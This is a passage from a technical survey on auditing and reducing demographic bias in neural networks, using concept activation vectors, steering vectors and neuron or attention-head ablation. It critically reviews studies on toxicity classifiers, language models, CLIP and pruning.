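| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

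Praise for Black or gay people pushed the classifier towards "toxic" almost as consistently as abuse did. For "disabled people", the classifier made the opposite error and lost its sensitivity to negative sentences. Sentences about "these things" all scored 0, so the sentence structure is unlikely to have caused the high scores.

This is stronger evidence than the apron result because the sentences differ only in the group and the adjective, but it covers only one sentence pattern and one classifier. Nejadgholi and colleagues also appended the generic "They are" sentences to tweets and measured the change in probability. Very negative sentences raised the probability of "toxicity" by 0.22 on average, and very positive ones lowered it by 0.01. They report no such changes for the sentences about identity groups.

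A control experiment shows that a low score does not rule out a real effect. The researchers mixed very negative and very positive sentences into one concept. Adding these sentences raised the probability of toxicity by 0.11, nearly as much as the 0.12 for negative sentences, but the mixed concept's TCAV score was only 0.01. The researchers consider this a strength, because TCAV picks out concepts that the network has learned as a coherent feature. For the same reason, an auditor whose concept examples are too varied could miss a bias.

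Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, tested whether CAVs for identity groups work on new text. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if a classifier finds every example of a group and never flags a wrong one. On short biographies, gender CAVs scored 0.91 when the training and test texts came from the same dataset, but 0.45 when the CAVs came from a different one. On online comments, the average over several attributes was 0.38 with CAVs from the same dataset and 0.23 with CAVs from another dataset.

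Schröder and colleagues got weaker results for race and disability than for gender and religion across the methods they tested, and found none of the methods convincing "out-of-the-box". Some of the transfers were very demanding. For example, CAVs trained on texts that mention race scored 0.08 at recognising texts written in African American English. The study didn't measure sensitivity, but its results matter for anyone who does, because a vector that fails to recognise a group in the audited texts can't be used to show that a model ignores that group.

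### Steering language models in simulated decisions

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) applied the idea to language models making simulated decisions about credit, criminal trials, university admissions and medical questions. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Cyberey and colleagues computed theirs as a difference of weighted means, giving more weight to texts for which the model's output leaned strongly towards one side, such as "female" or "male".

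The audit has four steps:

1. Remove explicit mentions of the attribute from the prompt, or set them to "unknown".
2. Subtract the part of the activation that lies along the vector, which moves it to a neutral point.
3. Add the vector multiplied by $\lambda$, for values from −1 (one end of the concept) to 1 (the other end), and record the model's output each time.
4. Fit a straight line to the outputs. Its slope is the average sensitivity.

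The slope estimates the same derivative as Kim and colleagues' formula, but from finite steps. The researchers checked it against the usual test, which changes the gender or race in the prompt and compares the answers. Both methods found little bias on admissions and medical questions, but they often disagreed on credit scoring. The table is in percentage points, and a negative number means the model was less likely to predict bad credit for women.

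| Model | Steering | Gender stated in the prompt | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.66 | +1.10 | −1.84 |

To check the method, Cyberey and colleagues added first names to the same 1,000 loan applications without stating a gender (last column). For Llama, names used almost exclusively by one gender produced a gap that the explicit test had missed and that was close to the steering result. However, the gap shrank to −1.26 when they included names that were about 90% female or male. The steering result therefore describes the effect of a very strong gender signal, stronger than many real applications would contain.

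Steering also changed the influence of other factors, such as credit history, less than names did. The share of the variation in predictions that came from these factors changed by at most 0.01 with steering and by up to 0.07 with names.

The results on race are harder to interpret, because steering the model and stating the defendant's race gave opposite results. In the trial task, the only evidence was a sentence the defendant had said, in either African American English or mainstream white English. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, steering towards "black" gave a sensitivity of +19.7 points for convictions, while swapping the dialect in the prompt gave a difference of 2.9 points. But when the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often than white ones. The other three models also had positive sensitivities under steering and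 convicted Black defendants less often when the prompt stated their race.

Cyberey and colleagues point out that two steering vectors from different datasets showed the same direction of bias in convictions. The size of the bias differed for Saul-7B, where the second vector gave only 4.6 points. It is also unclear how much a vector derived from dialect represents race and how much it represents a way of writing. No test like the one with names resolves this for the trial task.

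*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) tested an "expertise" direction in a hiring task. It likewise reports that behavioural measures often underestimate the distinctions that models encode, though models don't necessarily use those distinctions.

### Graders of spoken English

*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) measured encoding and influence separately in two automatic graders for English speaking tests, using data from 1,657 test-takers. One grader, built on BERT, uses a transcript, and the other, built on the speech model Whisper, also uses the recording. The paper measured influence as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the CAV and the gradient of the predicted score. A value of 1 means no sensitivity, and a value below 1 means that more of the concept raises the score.

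A classifier identified gender with 85% accuracy from the first layer tested in the Whisper grader, yet the influence measure was 1.02. In the BERT grader, gender was barely detectable, with accuracies of 57% and 52% in the two layers tested. Like Glocker and colleagues, the researchers conclude that encoding an attribute is not in itself evidence of bias. The 85% was measured on the same speakers used to train the classifier. With 2,048 neurons and fewer than 1,300 speakers with a recorded gender, some of that accuracy is probably due to overfitting.

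The BERT grader did seem to respond to first language. For "Dutch", the measure fell from 0.91 in a layer of 600 neurons to 0.52 in the next layer, which has 20. The researchers read this as growing sensitivity, but the difference in layer size could produce the same drop. The cosine between two random directions in a layer of $m$ neurons is typically about $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.04 with 600 neurons and 0.22 with 20. The Dutch cosines, 0.09 and 0.48, are each a little more than twice the typical random value for their layer.

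A real sensitivity to "Dutch" would not have to be unfair either. Human examiners gave the Dutch speakers in the data 0.82 points more on average than everyone else, on a scale from 0 to 6, so a "Dutch" vector probably also represents good English. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) showed how serious this problem can be. CAV scores stayed high even for a feature that a skin-cancer model had never seen in training. To check for this problem, Labroo and colleagues compare each sensitivity with the gap in human scores. The one result such a gap could not explain was a slight sensitivity against women (1.11) in the BERT grader's last layer, because women and men had the same average score. This is weak evidence, since the gender vector was only 52% accurate.

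### Sensitivity and equal outcomes

A model's sensitivity to gender does not determine whether it meets a group fairness criterion. Suppose an employer's model selects every applicant who scores at least 60 on an exam, and women score 5 points lower than men throughout the range. The model has no sensitivity to gender but fails demographic parity. Adding 5 points to every woman's score would make the selection rates equal, but the model would then depend directly on gender.

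Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, demonstrated the first of these cases on the Adult Income data. They retrained a model with a penalty on the influence of the "sex" column until its output no longer depended on that column. The demographic parity gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the original and retrained models made the same prediction for more than 98% of people in the test data.

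To find out why, Begley and colleagues divided the parity gap among the input columns using Shapley values, which average each column's contribution over all the orders in which the columns could be added. The shares sum to the total gap. After retraining, the share for sex was zero, but the shares for marital status and relationship had grown because the model was now using those columns as proxies for sex. The relationship column is nearly a substitute for sex, since its values include "husband" and "wife".

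This is strong evidence against using dependence on a protected column as a measure of group fairness. It is weaker evidence against CAVs, which Begley and colleagues didn't test. A "female" CAV from a hidden layer would probably be entangled with marital status and relationship, so the retrained model might still show high sensitivity to "female". That would help an auditor who wants to catch proxies, but the auditor couldn't tell from the score whether the model uses sex or marital status.

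Defenders of sensitivity measures reply that they address a different question, which is how a model reaches its decisions. Nejadgholi and colleagues call a classifier unfair if it ignores or overuses a feature for some groups compared with others. They cite the lawsuit against Harvard, in which the plaintiffs argued that the university gave less weight to the achievements of Asian American applicants. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of over 300 publications, describes two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. A model approves both, so equal approval rates would not reveal that it penalises one more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income.

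The reply is reasonable, but it limits what a sensitivity score can prove. Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations computed after training can't be used to certify that a model is fair, and Nejadgholi and colleagues say that finding the expected sensitivities doesn't guarantee fairness either. An unexpected sensitivity is still a reason to investigate the model.

Demographic parity and equalized odds are the right measures of whether a system treats groups differently in practice and by how much. Sensitivity scores need access to the model's layers and good concept examples, but they don't need a record of correct outcomes, which equalized odds does. They are most useful for forming hypotheses about what causes a gap and for finding the layers involved.

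Comparing the gap between groups with the model's sensitivity to the attribute narrows down the possible explanations. A large gap with low sensitivity suggests that the model uses proxies the CAV doesn't capture, or that the groups really differ in the data. A small gap with high sensitivity may mean that two biases cancel out in the test population, in which case the gap could reappear when the mix of applicants changes.

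## Finding neurons with a concept vector and switching them off

A CAV combines neurons, often thousands of them, so an engineer who wants to weaken a network's dependence on gender by switching neurons off needs a rule for choosing which ones. One option is to rank neurons by their weight in the vector, and another is to rank them by how much each one contributes to the conceptual sensitivity. The two rankings can differ even in a layer with three neurons.

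### Ranking the neurons

Ranking by weight needs only the CAV. In the running example, the vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0), so the neurons rank in the order 1, 2, 3. The squared weights add up to 1, so we can read them as shares of the vector, here 64%, 36% and 0%. A CAV in a real layer can be much less concentrated. If 2,048 neurons had equal weights, the top 11 would hold about 0.5% of the vector, and removing them would barely affect the concept. In a convolutional layer, switching off a channel removes its activation at every grid position, so the analyst would sum each channel's squared weights over all positions before ranking the channels.

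The other ranking multiplies each weight by the logit's gradient:

$$c_j = v_j\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial a_j}.$$

These products add up to the conceptual sensitivity. For a picture with activations (1, 2, 0.5), they are −0.8, +1.2 and 0, so neuron 2 now ranks first. Neuron 1 has a larger weight in the CAV, but raising its activation lowers the logit.

The weight describes how strongly a neuron represents the concept, while the contribution also depends on how the rest of the network uses that neuron. Contributions are more relevant to removing a bias, because a neuron can have a large weight in the CAV and no effect on the prediction. But they vary from picture to picture. In the earlier class of ten pictures, $a_2$ was above 1 in six and below 1 in four. Neuron 2 contributes 1.2 in each of the six and nothing in the other four, so its average contribution is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. Neuron 1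 contributes −0.8 in all ten, so it ranks first again when neurons are ranked by the average size of their contributions. Neuron 2 is still the only one with a positive contribution, so a list of "top concept neurons" is hard to interpret unless the analyst says whether the ranking took sign into account.

Any fault in the CAV affects both rankings. A filter CAV can give a large weight to a neuron that carries only noise, so a pattern CAV is the safer starting point. If the "female" CAV is entangled with the concept of neckties, the rankings will also include neurons that respond to neckties.

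Transformers, the networks behind most language models, need an extra step. Their layers add their outputs to a shared vector called the residual stream, and researchers often compute concept vectors there. The coordinates of that stream are not neurons. The neurons are in blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), and each one adds its activation $m_j$ times a fixed output vector $u_j$ to the stream. The amount it adds along a concept is therefore

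$$m_j\,(u_j \cdot v).$$

If a neuron's output vector is (0.3, 0.4, 0) and the CAV is (0.8, 0.6, 0), each unit of the neuron's activation adds 0.48 in the direction of the CAV. An analyst can rank neurons by this amount, although the ranking doesn't account for what later layers do with the result.

### Switching neurons off in the three-neuron layer

The picture with activations (1, 2, 0.5) has a logit of 2.5 and a component of 2.0 along the CAV. The table shows how setting neurons to zero affects both. The last three columns give the logits for a typical concept picture, with activations (1.8, 1.6, 0.5), and a typical picture without the concept, with activations (1.0, 1.0, 0.5).

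| Neurons set to zero | Component along the CAV | Logit | Logit, typical picture with the concept | Logit, typical picture without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Neuron 1 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | +1.2 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Switching off neuron 1, the top neuron by weight, removes 40% of the concept component but triples the gap between the groups, because neuron 1 had been offsetting part of the advantage that neuron 2 gave to pictures with the concept. Switching off neuron 2, the top neuron by contribution, puts those pictures at a disadvantage instead.

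Only removing both neurons closes the gap, at a price. The activations (1, 2) of the first two neurons are a sum of two parts:

$$(1,\,2) = 2.0 \times (0.8,\,0.6) + 1.0 \times (-0.6,\,0.8).$$

The second part is perpendicular to the CAV, so it contains none of the concept as the CAV defines it, but zeroing both neurons deletes this part too. If neuron 2 also responds to an applicant's experience, the network can no longer use that information. Projection subtracts only the part along the CAV, so it would keep the second part.

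The logit also depends on which value replaces the activation. If the engineer sets neuron 1 to its average over all the pictures, 1.4, the logit for the picture at (1, 2, 0.5) falls from 2.5 to 2.1, whereas zeroing the neuron raised it to 3.5. The gap between the typical pictures is 1.2 either way, because neuron 1 contributes the same constant to both. Replacing a neuron with its average usually disturbs the network less, but any threshold for a favourable decision may need adjusting after either kind of ablation.

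As before, the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a large change. With an activation of 2 and a slope of 2, switching off neuron 2 should lower the logit by 4, but the actual drop is 2. The most reliable way to find a neuron's effect is to switch it off and run the network again, but this takes a lot of computation for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons and many test examples.

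### Gender neurons in GPT-2

No published study appears to rank a classifier's individual neurons by a CAV, switch them off, and report demographic parity or equalized odds, so the evidence is indirect. The closest experiment is on GPT-2 large, a language model with 774 million parameters. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) used concept vectors to reduce the number of runs needed to test every neuron by ablation. Testing $n$ neurons on $m$ examples takes $n \times m$ runs, and replacing the examples with a single vector reduces that to $n$.

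Their procedure for gender was as follows:

1. Collect 2,000 sentences from biographies of people in stereotypically male professions and 2,000 for stereotypically female ones. The researchers classified the professions by hand.
2. Average the last layer's activations over all the words in each set, which gives one "male" vector and one "female" vector.
3. Feed a vector into the model in place of a word.
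4. Switch off each neuron in turn and record how the probabilities of words such as "he", "father" and "king" change, and likewise for "she", "mother" and "queen".
5. Rank the neurons by the difference between the two effects.

For the "male" vector, the score of neuron $j$ is

$$E_j = \sum_{t \in \text{male words}} \left|\Delta_j \log p(t)\right| \;-\; \sum_{t \in \text{female words}} \left|\Delta_j \log p(t)\right|,$$

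where $\Delta_j \log p(t)$ is the change in the logarithm of word $t$'s probability when neuron $j$ is off. The "female" score swaps the two sums.

These vectors are not CAVs in the strict sense because the researchers did not subtract counterexamples, so much of each vector must represent what all biographies have in common. The method relies mostly on the gendered word lists to separate gender from everything else. The calculation in step 4 also includes only the neuron's direct effect on the output, skipping the layers in between.

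The absolute values create the same problem as ranking by weight. Suppose switching off one neuron lowers the total log-probability of the male words by 0.5, and switching off another raises it by 0.5. Each also changes the total for the female words by 0.1. Both neurons score 0.4, although the first was promoting male words and the second was suppressing them.

Kavuri and colleagues tested the neurons on 561 pairs of sentences from IndiBias, a collection of stereotypes in the Indian context. Each pair has a stereotypical sentence and a non-stereotypical one, and an unbiased model should prefer each kind about half the time. In a separate test, they gave the model biographies from another dataset and checked whether it then assigned more probability to masculine or feminine words. The table combines the two tests.

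| Neurons switched off | Stereotypical sentence preferred | Other sentence preferred | Men identified correctly | Women identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 344 (61.3%) | 217 | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 "male" | 311 (55.4%) | 250 | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| 3 "male" | 314 (56.0%) | 247 | 11.9% | 99.1% |
| 5 "male" | 293 (52.2%) | 268 | 7.5% | 99.1% |
| 11 "male" | 282 (50.3%) | 279 | 5.0% | 99.2% |
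| 11 "female" | 281 (50.1%) | 280 | 96.5% | 2.9% |

On the stereotype pairs, the count fell from 344 to 282 out of 561, which looks excellent. Chance would move the count by about 12 either way, so it does not explain the drop. Switching off one "male" and one "female" neuron together worked about as well, splitting the pairs 284 to 277.

On the biographies, however, switching off 11 "male" neurons made the model treat almost everyone as a woman, and the gap in accuracy between men and women rose from 3 percentage points to 94. Kavuri and colleagues reasonably present this as confirmation that the neurons represent gender. But the result is very bad for fairness, since equalized odds requires equal error rates for men and women.

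The two results may have the same cause. Suppose each pair has one sentence about a man and one about a woman, and the sentence about the woman is the stereotypical one in half the pairs. A model that always preferred the sentence about the woman would choose the stereotype 50% of the time. A model that understood neither sentence would also score 50%. A score of 50% therefore doesn't show whether the model has become fairer, been damaged, or gained a new bias in the other direction.

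The pattern of errors also suggests that the information about gender is still there. Accuracy collapsed for one group and rose slightly for the other, as it would if every biography's balance between masculine and feminine words had shifted by a similar amount. Erasing the information should have moved accuracy towards chance for both groups. If the balance did shift, adding a constant to the masculine side would restore much of the lost accuracy, but Kavuri and colleagues don't report such a test. The accuracies are also hard to reconcile with the stated sample of 400 biographies. They change by as little as 0.02 points from one row of the original results to the next, but a single biography would change them by at least 0.25 points, so the figures must come from a larger sample or from an average over several samples.

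The gender tests have no control in which randomly chosen neurons are switched off. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that many explanation methods, even ones based on interventions, produce plausible results for networks with random weights. Switching off eleven random neurons would probably not shift gender predictions by 90 points, but it might well move a stereotype score from 61% towards 50%.

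A further experiment in *NEAT* shows why harmless test cases are needed. *NEAT* built a vector from 2,000 hateful comments, switched off the top 10 neurons and asked the model to predict the last word of ten hateful sentences. The average probability of the correct word fell to 0.0005%, while seven other ranking methods left it at 0.7% or higher. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 word pieces, so random guessing would give the correct one a probability of 0.002%, four times the edited model's figure. A model that had lost only its tendency towards hate should do better than random guessing. Without results for ordinary sentences, general damage explains the drop at least as well as the loss of that tendency.

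The same difficulty arises with neurons chosen without concept vectors. *GKnow* (2026) reports that switching off neurons selected for their link to stereotyped predictions also significantly changed a model's predictions about factual gender.

### Attention heads in CLIP

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger experiment, with a proper control, on image classification. It studies CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space so that a photo of a nurse is close to the word "nurse". CLIP can therefore classify a photo by finding the closest job title. It correctly classified 64.3% of 25,416 photos of people in 42 professions.

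They removed attention heads instead of neurons, which are much smaller units. CLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer with 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in total. Each head collects information from some patches of the image and adds a vector to the residual stream.

The concept vectors came from text. For "female", the researchers averaged the embeddings of five phrases, including "Woman" and "Feminine face". They didn't need example photos or a linear classifier because CLIP already places words and images in the same space. They then averaged each head's output over all the photos of a profession and measured its cosine similarity to the text vectors for the job and for "male", "female" and "non-binary". A head became a suspect if, for at least one profession, it met two conditions:

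- The largest similarity to a gender vector, ignoring signs, exceeded the second largest by more than a set threshold.
- The similarity to the job vector, again ignoring the sign, exceeded another threshold.

Like ranking by weight, this rule measures alignment with the concept, not the effect on the prediction. It can also miss heads that separate "female" from "male". If a head has a similarity of +0.10 to "female" and −0.10 to "male", the difference between the absolute values is zero, so the rule does not select it.

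The researchers then replaced each suspect head's output with its average over all the photos. They measured bias with Cramér's V, a statistic for the association between two categories. Within each true profession, they compared the jobs that the model predicted for men and for women. With two genders,

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of photos and $\chi^2$ measures how far the predictions are from being independent of gender. Suppose the model labels 60 of 100 male doctors "doctor" and 40 "nurse", and does the reverse for 100 female doctors. All four expected counts are 50, so $\chi^2$ is 4 × 10²/50 = 8 and $V$ is 0.2. A value of 0 in every profession would amount to equalized odds, because the predictions would not depend on gender once the true job is known.

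Four heads in the last layers appeared to be tied to gender, and three to age. The controls were ten random sets with the same number of heads from the same layers.

| Attribute | Heads replaced | Cramér's V | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | None | 0.381 | 64.30% |
| Gender | Four suspects | 0.362 | 64.72% |
| Gender | Four random heads (average) | 0.381 | 64.16% |
| Age | None | 0.224 | 64.30% |
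| Age | Three suspects | 0.222 | 64.50% |
| Age | Three random heads (average) | 0.226 | 63.87% |

For gender, the random sets of heads varied by only about 0.002, so the 0.019 drop from switching off the suspect heads reflects a real difference between them and typical heads. That drop is only 5% of the original bias.

The control has a weakness, which Yasser and colleagues acknowledge. They tried 2,400 combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one with the lowest V among those that did not reduce accuracy, using the same photos as for the final result. The random sets were not selected this way. If V varies normally between random sets, the lowest of 2,400 would be about 0.007 below average, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The accuracy gain is less certain because it is about two standard deviations above the random average, which is not much for a result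 chosen from so many combinations. Testing on new photos would settle both points.

It is also unclear how much the concept vectors helped to find these heads. Head 4 in the final layer produced 87% of the bias reduction for doctors and about 90% for craftspeople. An engineer could probably have found it without concept vectors by replacing each of the 384 heads in turn. A separate method that labels heads with phrases gave the same head descriptions such as "A photo of a woman", which is some independent support for its link to gender.

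The results for some professions changed much more than the average. Before the ablation, the model labelled 78.2% of female doctors "nurse" and 13.4% "doctor". Afterwards the figures were 55.3% and 29.6%. The results for male doctors barely changed, so the gap in correct predictions between male and female doctors fell from 24 points to 9. But accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points, because the model now labelled more of them "doctor". Of the 19 professions with a significant gender bias, 11 gained accuracy, 7 lost it and one stayed the same.

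For craftspeople, the gap reversed. Before ablation, the model recognised 41.5% of the men and 31.6% of the women. Afterwards, it recognised 38.6% of the men and 41.1% of the women. Removing neuron 2 from the three-neuron layer overshot in the same way, but by much more. Yasser and colleagues say that ablation is useful for diagnosing bias but not enough to remove it, because it can push predictions towards another bias.

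Replacing the three age heads had almost no effect on age bias. For security guards, the profession with the largest age bias, the model recognised 89.3% of young people and 44.8% of older ones. The replacement left the figure for older guards unchanged and slightly raised V, from 0.238 to 0.247. The data include only 29 older guards, so small changes in these figures mean little.

Switching off the three "age" heads lowered the gender bias by 0.015, several times the effect on the age bias, because head 4 in the final layer is on both the age and gender lists. Yasser and colleagues suggest that CLIP spreads age over more of the network than gender, but they leave open whether the text vectors were bad at finding the right heads. In either case, the procedure worked for gender but failed for age in the same model.

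### Pruning guided by a concept

Engineers often prune a network, permanently removing channels to make it smaller and faster. A linear classifier that measures how much a layer reveals about gender could in principle help them decide what to prune. *CutClean* (Magliolo, Pastore and colleagues, 2026) introduced a pruning method of this kind to protect privacy. It attaches a linear classifier for a private attribute, much like the one behind a CAV, to every block of a network.

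The classifiers don't choose which channels go, however. *CutClean* works in three stages:

1. Train the network on its main task with an added penalty whenever the classifiers can extract the private attribute. The researchers did this for 400 passes over the data.
2. In each layer, remove the channels with the smallest average weights, whatever those channels represent. Retrain the result for 10 passes, still with the penalty.
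3. Repeat this for different amounts of pruning. Among the versions in which the last classifier's accuracy is below a limit, such as 65% for a two-way attribute, keep the one that is best at the main task.

The method reduced leakage a lot in four tests with ResNet18. Two tests used CelebA faces and a sensitive personal attribute. In the other two, the "private" attribute was the background of a bird photo or the type of distortion applied to an image. The table shows how accurately the last linear classifier could identify the attribute. The first two columns of results are from validation data and the third is from test data.

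| Main task | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty, before pruning | After pruning and retraining | Channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 90.6% | 51.1% | 62.7% | 60% |
| Heavy make-up | 81.5% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 30% |
| Type of bird | 91.5% | 69.2% | 64.6% | 20% |
| Object in a distorted image | 64.4% | 14.6% | 13.3% | 10% |

Most of the reduction came before any pruning. In the blond-hair test, the classifier performed close to chance after the penalised training and improved after the researchers pruned and retrained the network. The success of *CutClean* is therefore evidence that training with a penalty works, but hardly any evidence that switching channels off does.

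Accuracy on the main task fell only slightly in most tests. For blond hair, test accuracy fell from 91.8% to 90.3%, and for make-up from 77.7% to 73.1%, with a wide margin of error. Retraining after pruning was essential. Without it, the procedure selected a bird classifier that had lost 95% of its channels and performed at chance on both the main task and the background.

Magliolo and colleagues report no fairness measure. They also balanced their datasets so that the private attribute was unrelated to the correct answer, which removes the correlation that makes many real models unfair. And even when a linear classifier scores low, a more flexible one might still recover the attribute.

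In *Concept-Aware Pruning via Disentangled Subspaces for Robust Convolutional Networks*, Danek and Ramaswamy do use a concept to decide what to prune. They tested their method on watermarks, which some classifiers use as a shortcut because stock photos of certain objects tend to have them. The method splits the 512 dimensions of one VGG16 layer into four perpendicular groups of 128, each meant to capture a different concept. An analyst identifies the group that represents watermarks, and the method sets that group to zero.

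Next, the method divides credit for the logit among the network's filters, the units that produce its channels, according to how much each contributed. Filters that mainly responded to the watermark now receive almost no credit, because their signal no longer reaches the output. The method removes 5% of the filters at a time, starting with those with the least credit, and briefly retrains the network after each round. Ordinary pruning by credit would instead keep a filter that strongly supports a shortcut.

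The results depended on how much the network needed the shortcut. When the task was to tell cartons from dugongs, which are marine mammals, the pruned network was more accurate than one pruned without removing the concept, and it made fewer mistakes on dugong photos with watermarks. When the task was to tell crates from packets, which look alike, there was no significant improvement on the watermarked packets. The original network had classified only about 60% of these correctly. Danek and Ramaswamy suggest that a network with few other clues may relearn the shortcut in a different part of the layer during retraining.

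Gender could behave like either case. If a hiring model has good information about qualifications, it might predict well without gender. But if gender and its proxies are among its best predictors, retraining on the same records is likely to make it relearn them. An engineer who retrains after an ablation should measure the group gaps again afterward.

In another demonstration, Danek and Ramaswamy removed the "ball" concept from a basketball classifier, and its heat maps shifted from the ball to jerseys, faces and court markings. Without this legitimate clue, the classifier relied more on the players, and perhaps on their gender or race, which earlier tests had linked to ImageNet's "basketball" class with conflicting results. Danek and Ramaswamy did not check whether it relied more on gender or race.

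### Single neurons or mixtures

All these methods depend on choosing the right unit to remove. Danek and Ramaswamy argue that groups of directions are more meaningful than individual neurons or filters. This was the usual view for several years because many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons. If gender were stored that way, switching off any one neuron would remove only a little of the information about gender, along with a little about many other concepts.

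Work from 2026 challenges this view for language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to untangle a model's activations. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimating that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job.

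A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that is positive for one kind of text and negative for another has two poles. Ablating the neuron by setting it to zero removes both. To remove one pole, an engineer could set only the activations with that sign to zero.

Cammarata argues that neurons that appear to mix several concepts have often extended a single idea. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and later "do it yourself". If a neuron for women developed in the same way, it might also respond to clothing or occupations associated with women. Removing it would remove some proxies along with the attribute, which could be useful, but it would also remove legitimate uses of the same words.

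However, one of the classifiers in the original TCAV studies was GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, and Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% were. Kim and colleagues found their strongest race signals near GoogLeNet's output, where its neurons are hardest to interpret. For such a network, a CAV may describe gender better than any short list of neurons.

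*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, reached similar conclusions about language models by studying what neurons add to the output. It reports that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. The same neuron can still affect unrelated texts at different times. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the author of a gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Likewise, a neuron that adds "she" could contribute to a stereotype about nurses in one sentence and to a correct reference to a queen in another. Switching it off would weaken both, which fits what *NEAT* found with biographies.

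A concept may need many neurons even if each neuron has only one function. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each input in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. They also say that some neurons are polysemantic.

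In a reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai questions how far that result generalises. The reply measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per word piece rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more neurons. An auditor of a bigger model may therefore find the neurons just as readable but have far more of them to check.

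It also matters where the analyst computes the vector. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlap in both places would cause too much interference. If that is right, gender is most naturally described as a mixture in the residual stream and in terms of individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. The analyst can use the earlier formula $m_j(u_j \cdot v)$ to find the neurons that write a given mixture into the stream.

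Mixtures of neurons still seem better for measuring a concept. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But using the neurons' output vectors to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods. So an auditor might measure sensitivity to gender with a CAV and then intervene on neurons.

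Whether switching off neurons is practical depends on how concentrated the attribute is, and the experiments don't establish a general pattern. In *NEAT*, switching off a single "female" neuron cut the model's accuracy for women from 95% to 14%. In CLIP, one head accounted for most of the improvement for female doctors, but removing four heads left 95% of the overall gender bias in place, and no small set of heads was responsible for age. An engineer can check the concentration before removing anything. If the ten neurons with the largest contributions account for most of the sensitivity to "female", switching them off is a reasonable experiment, but if it takes a thousand, switching them off will also remove whatever else they do.

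## Removing bias-related neurons found by other measures

Engineers can also choose which neurons to remove without using a concept activation vector (CAV). Some methods rank neurons by how much the output changes when they are turned off, and others by how strongly they react to a protected attribute. Ranking by contribution and ranking by CAV weight differ in the same way, so experiments with these methods also help show which kind of ranking is worth using.

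### Ranking neurons by their effect

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied to the parts of a network the same averaging that Begley and colleagues used for input columns. They start from a performance measure $V$ and calculate how much each of the $n$ filters in the set $N$ adds to it, averaged over every combination $S$ of other filters that could be switched on:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

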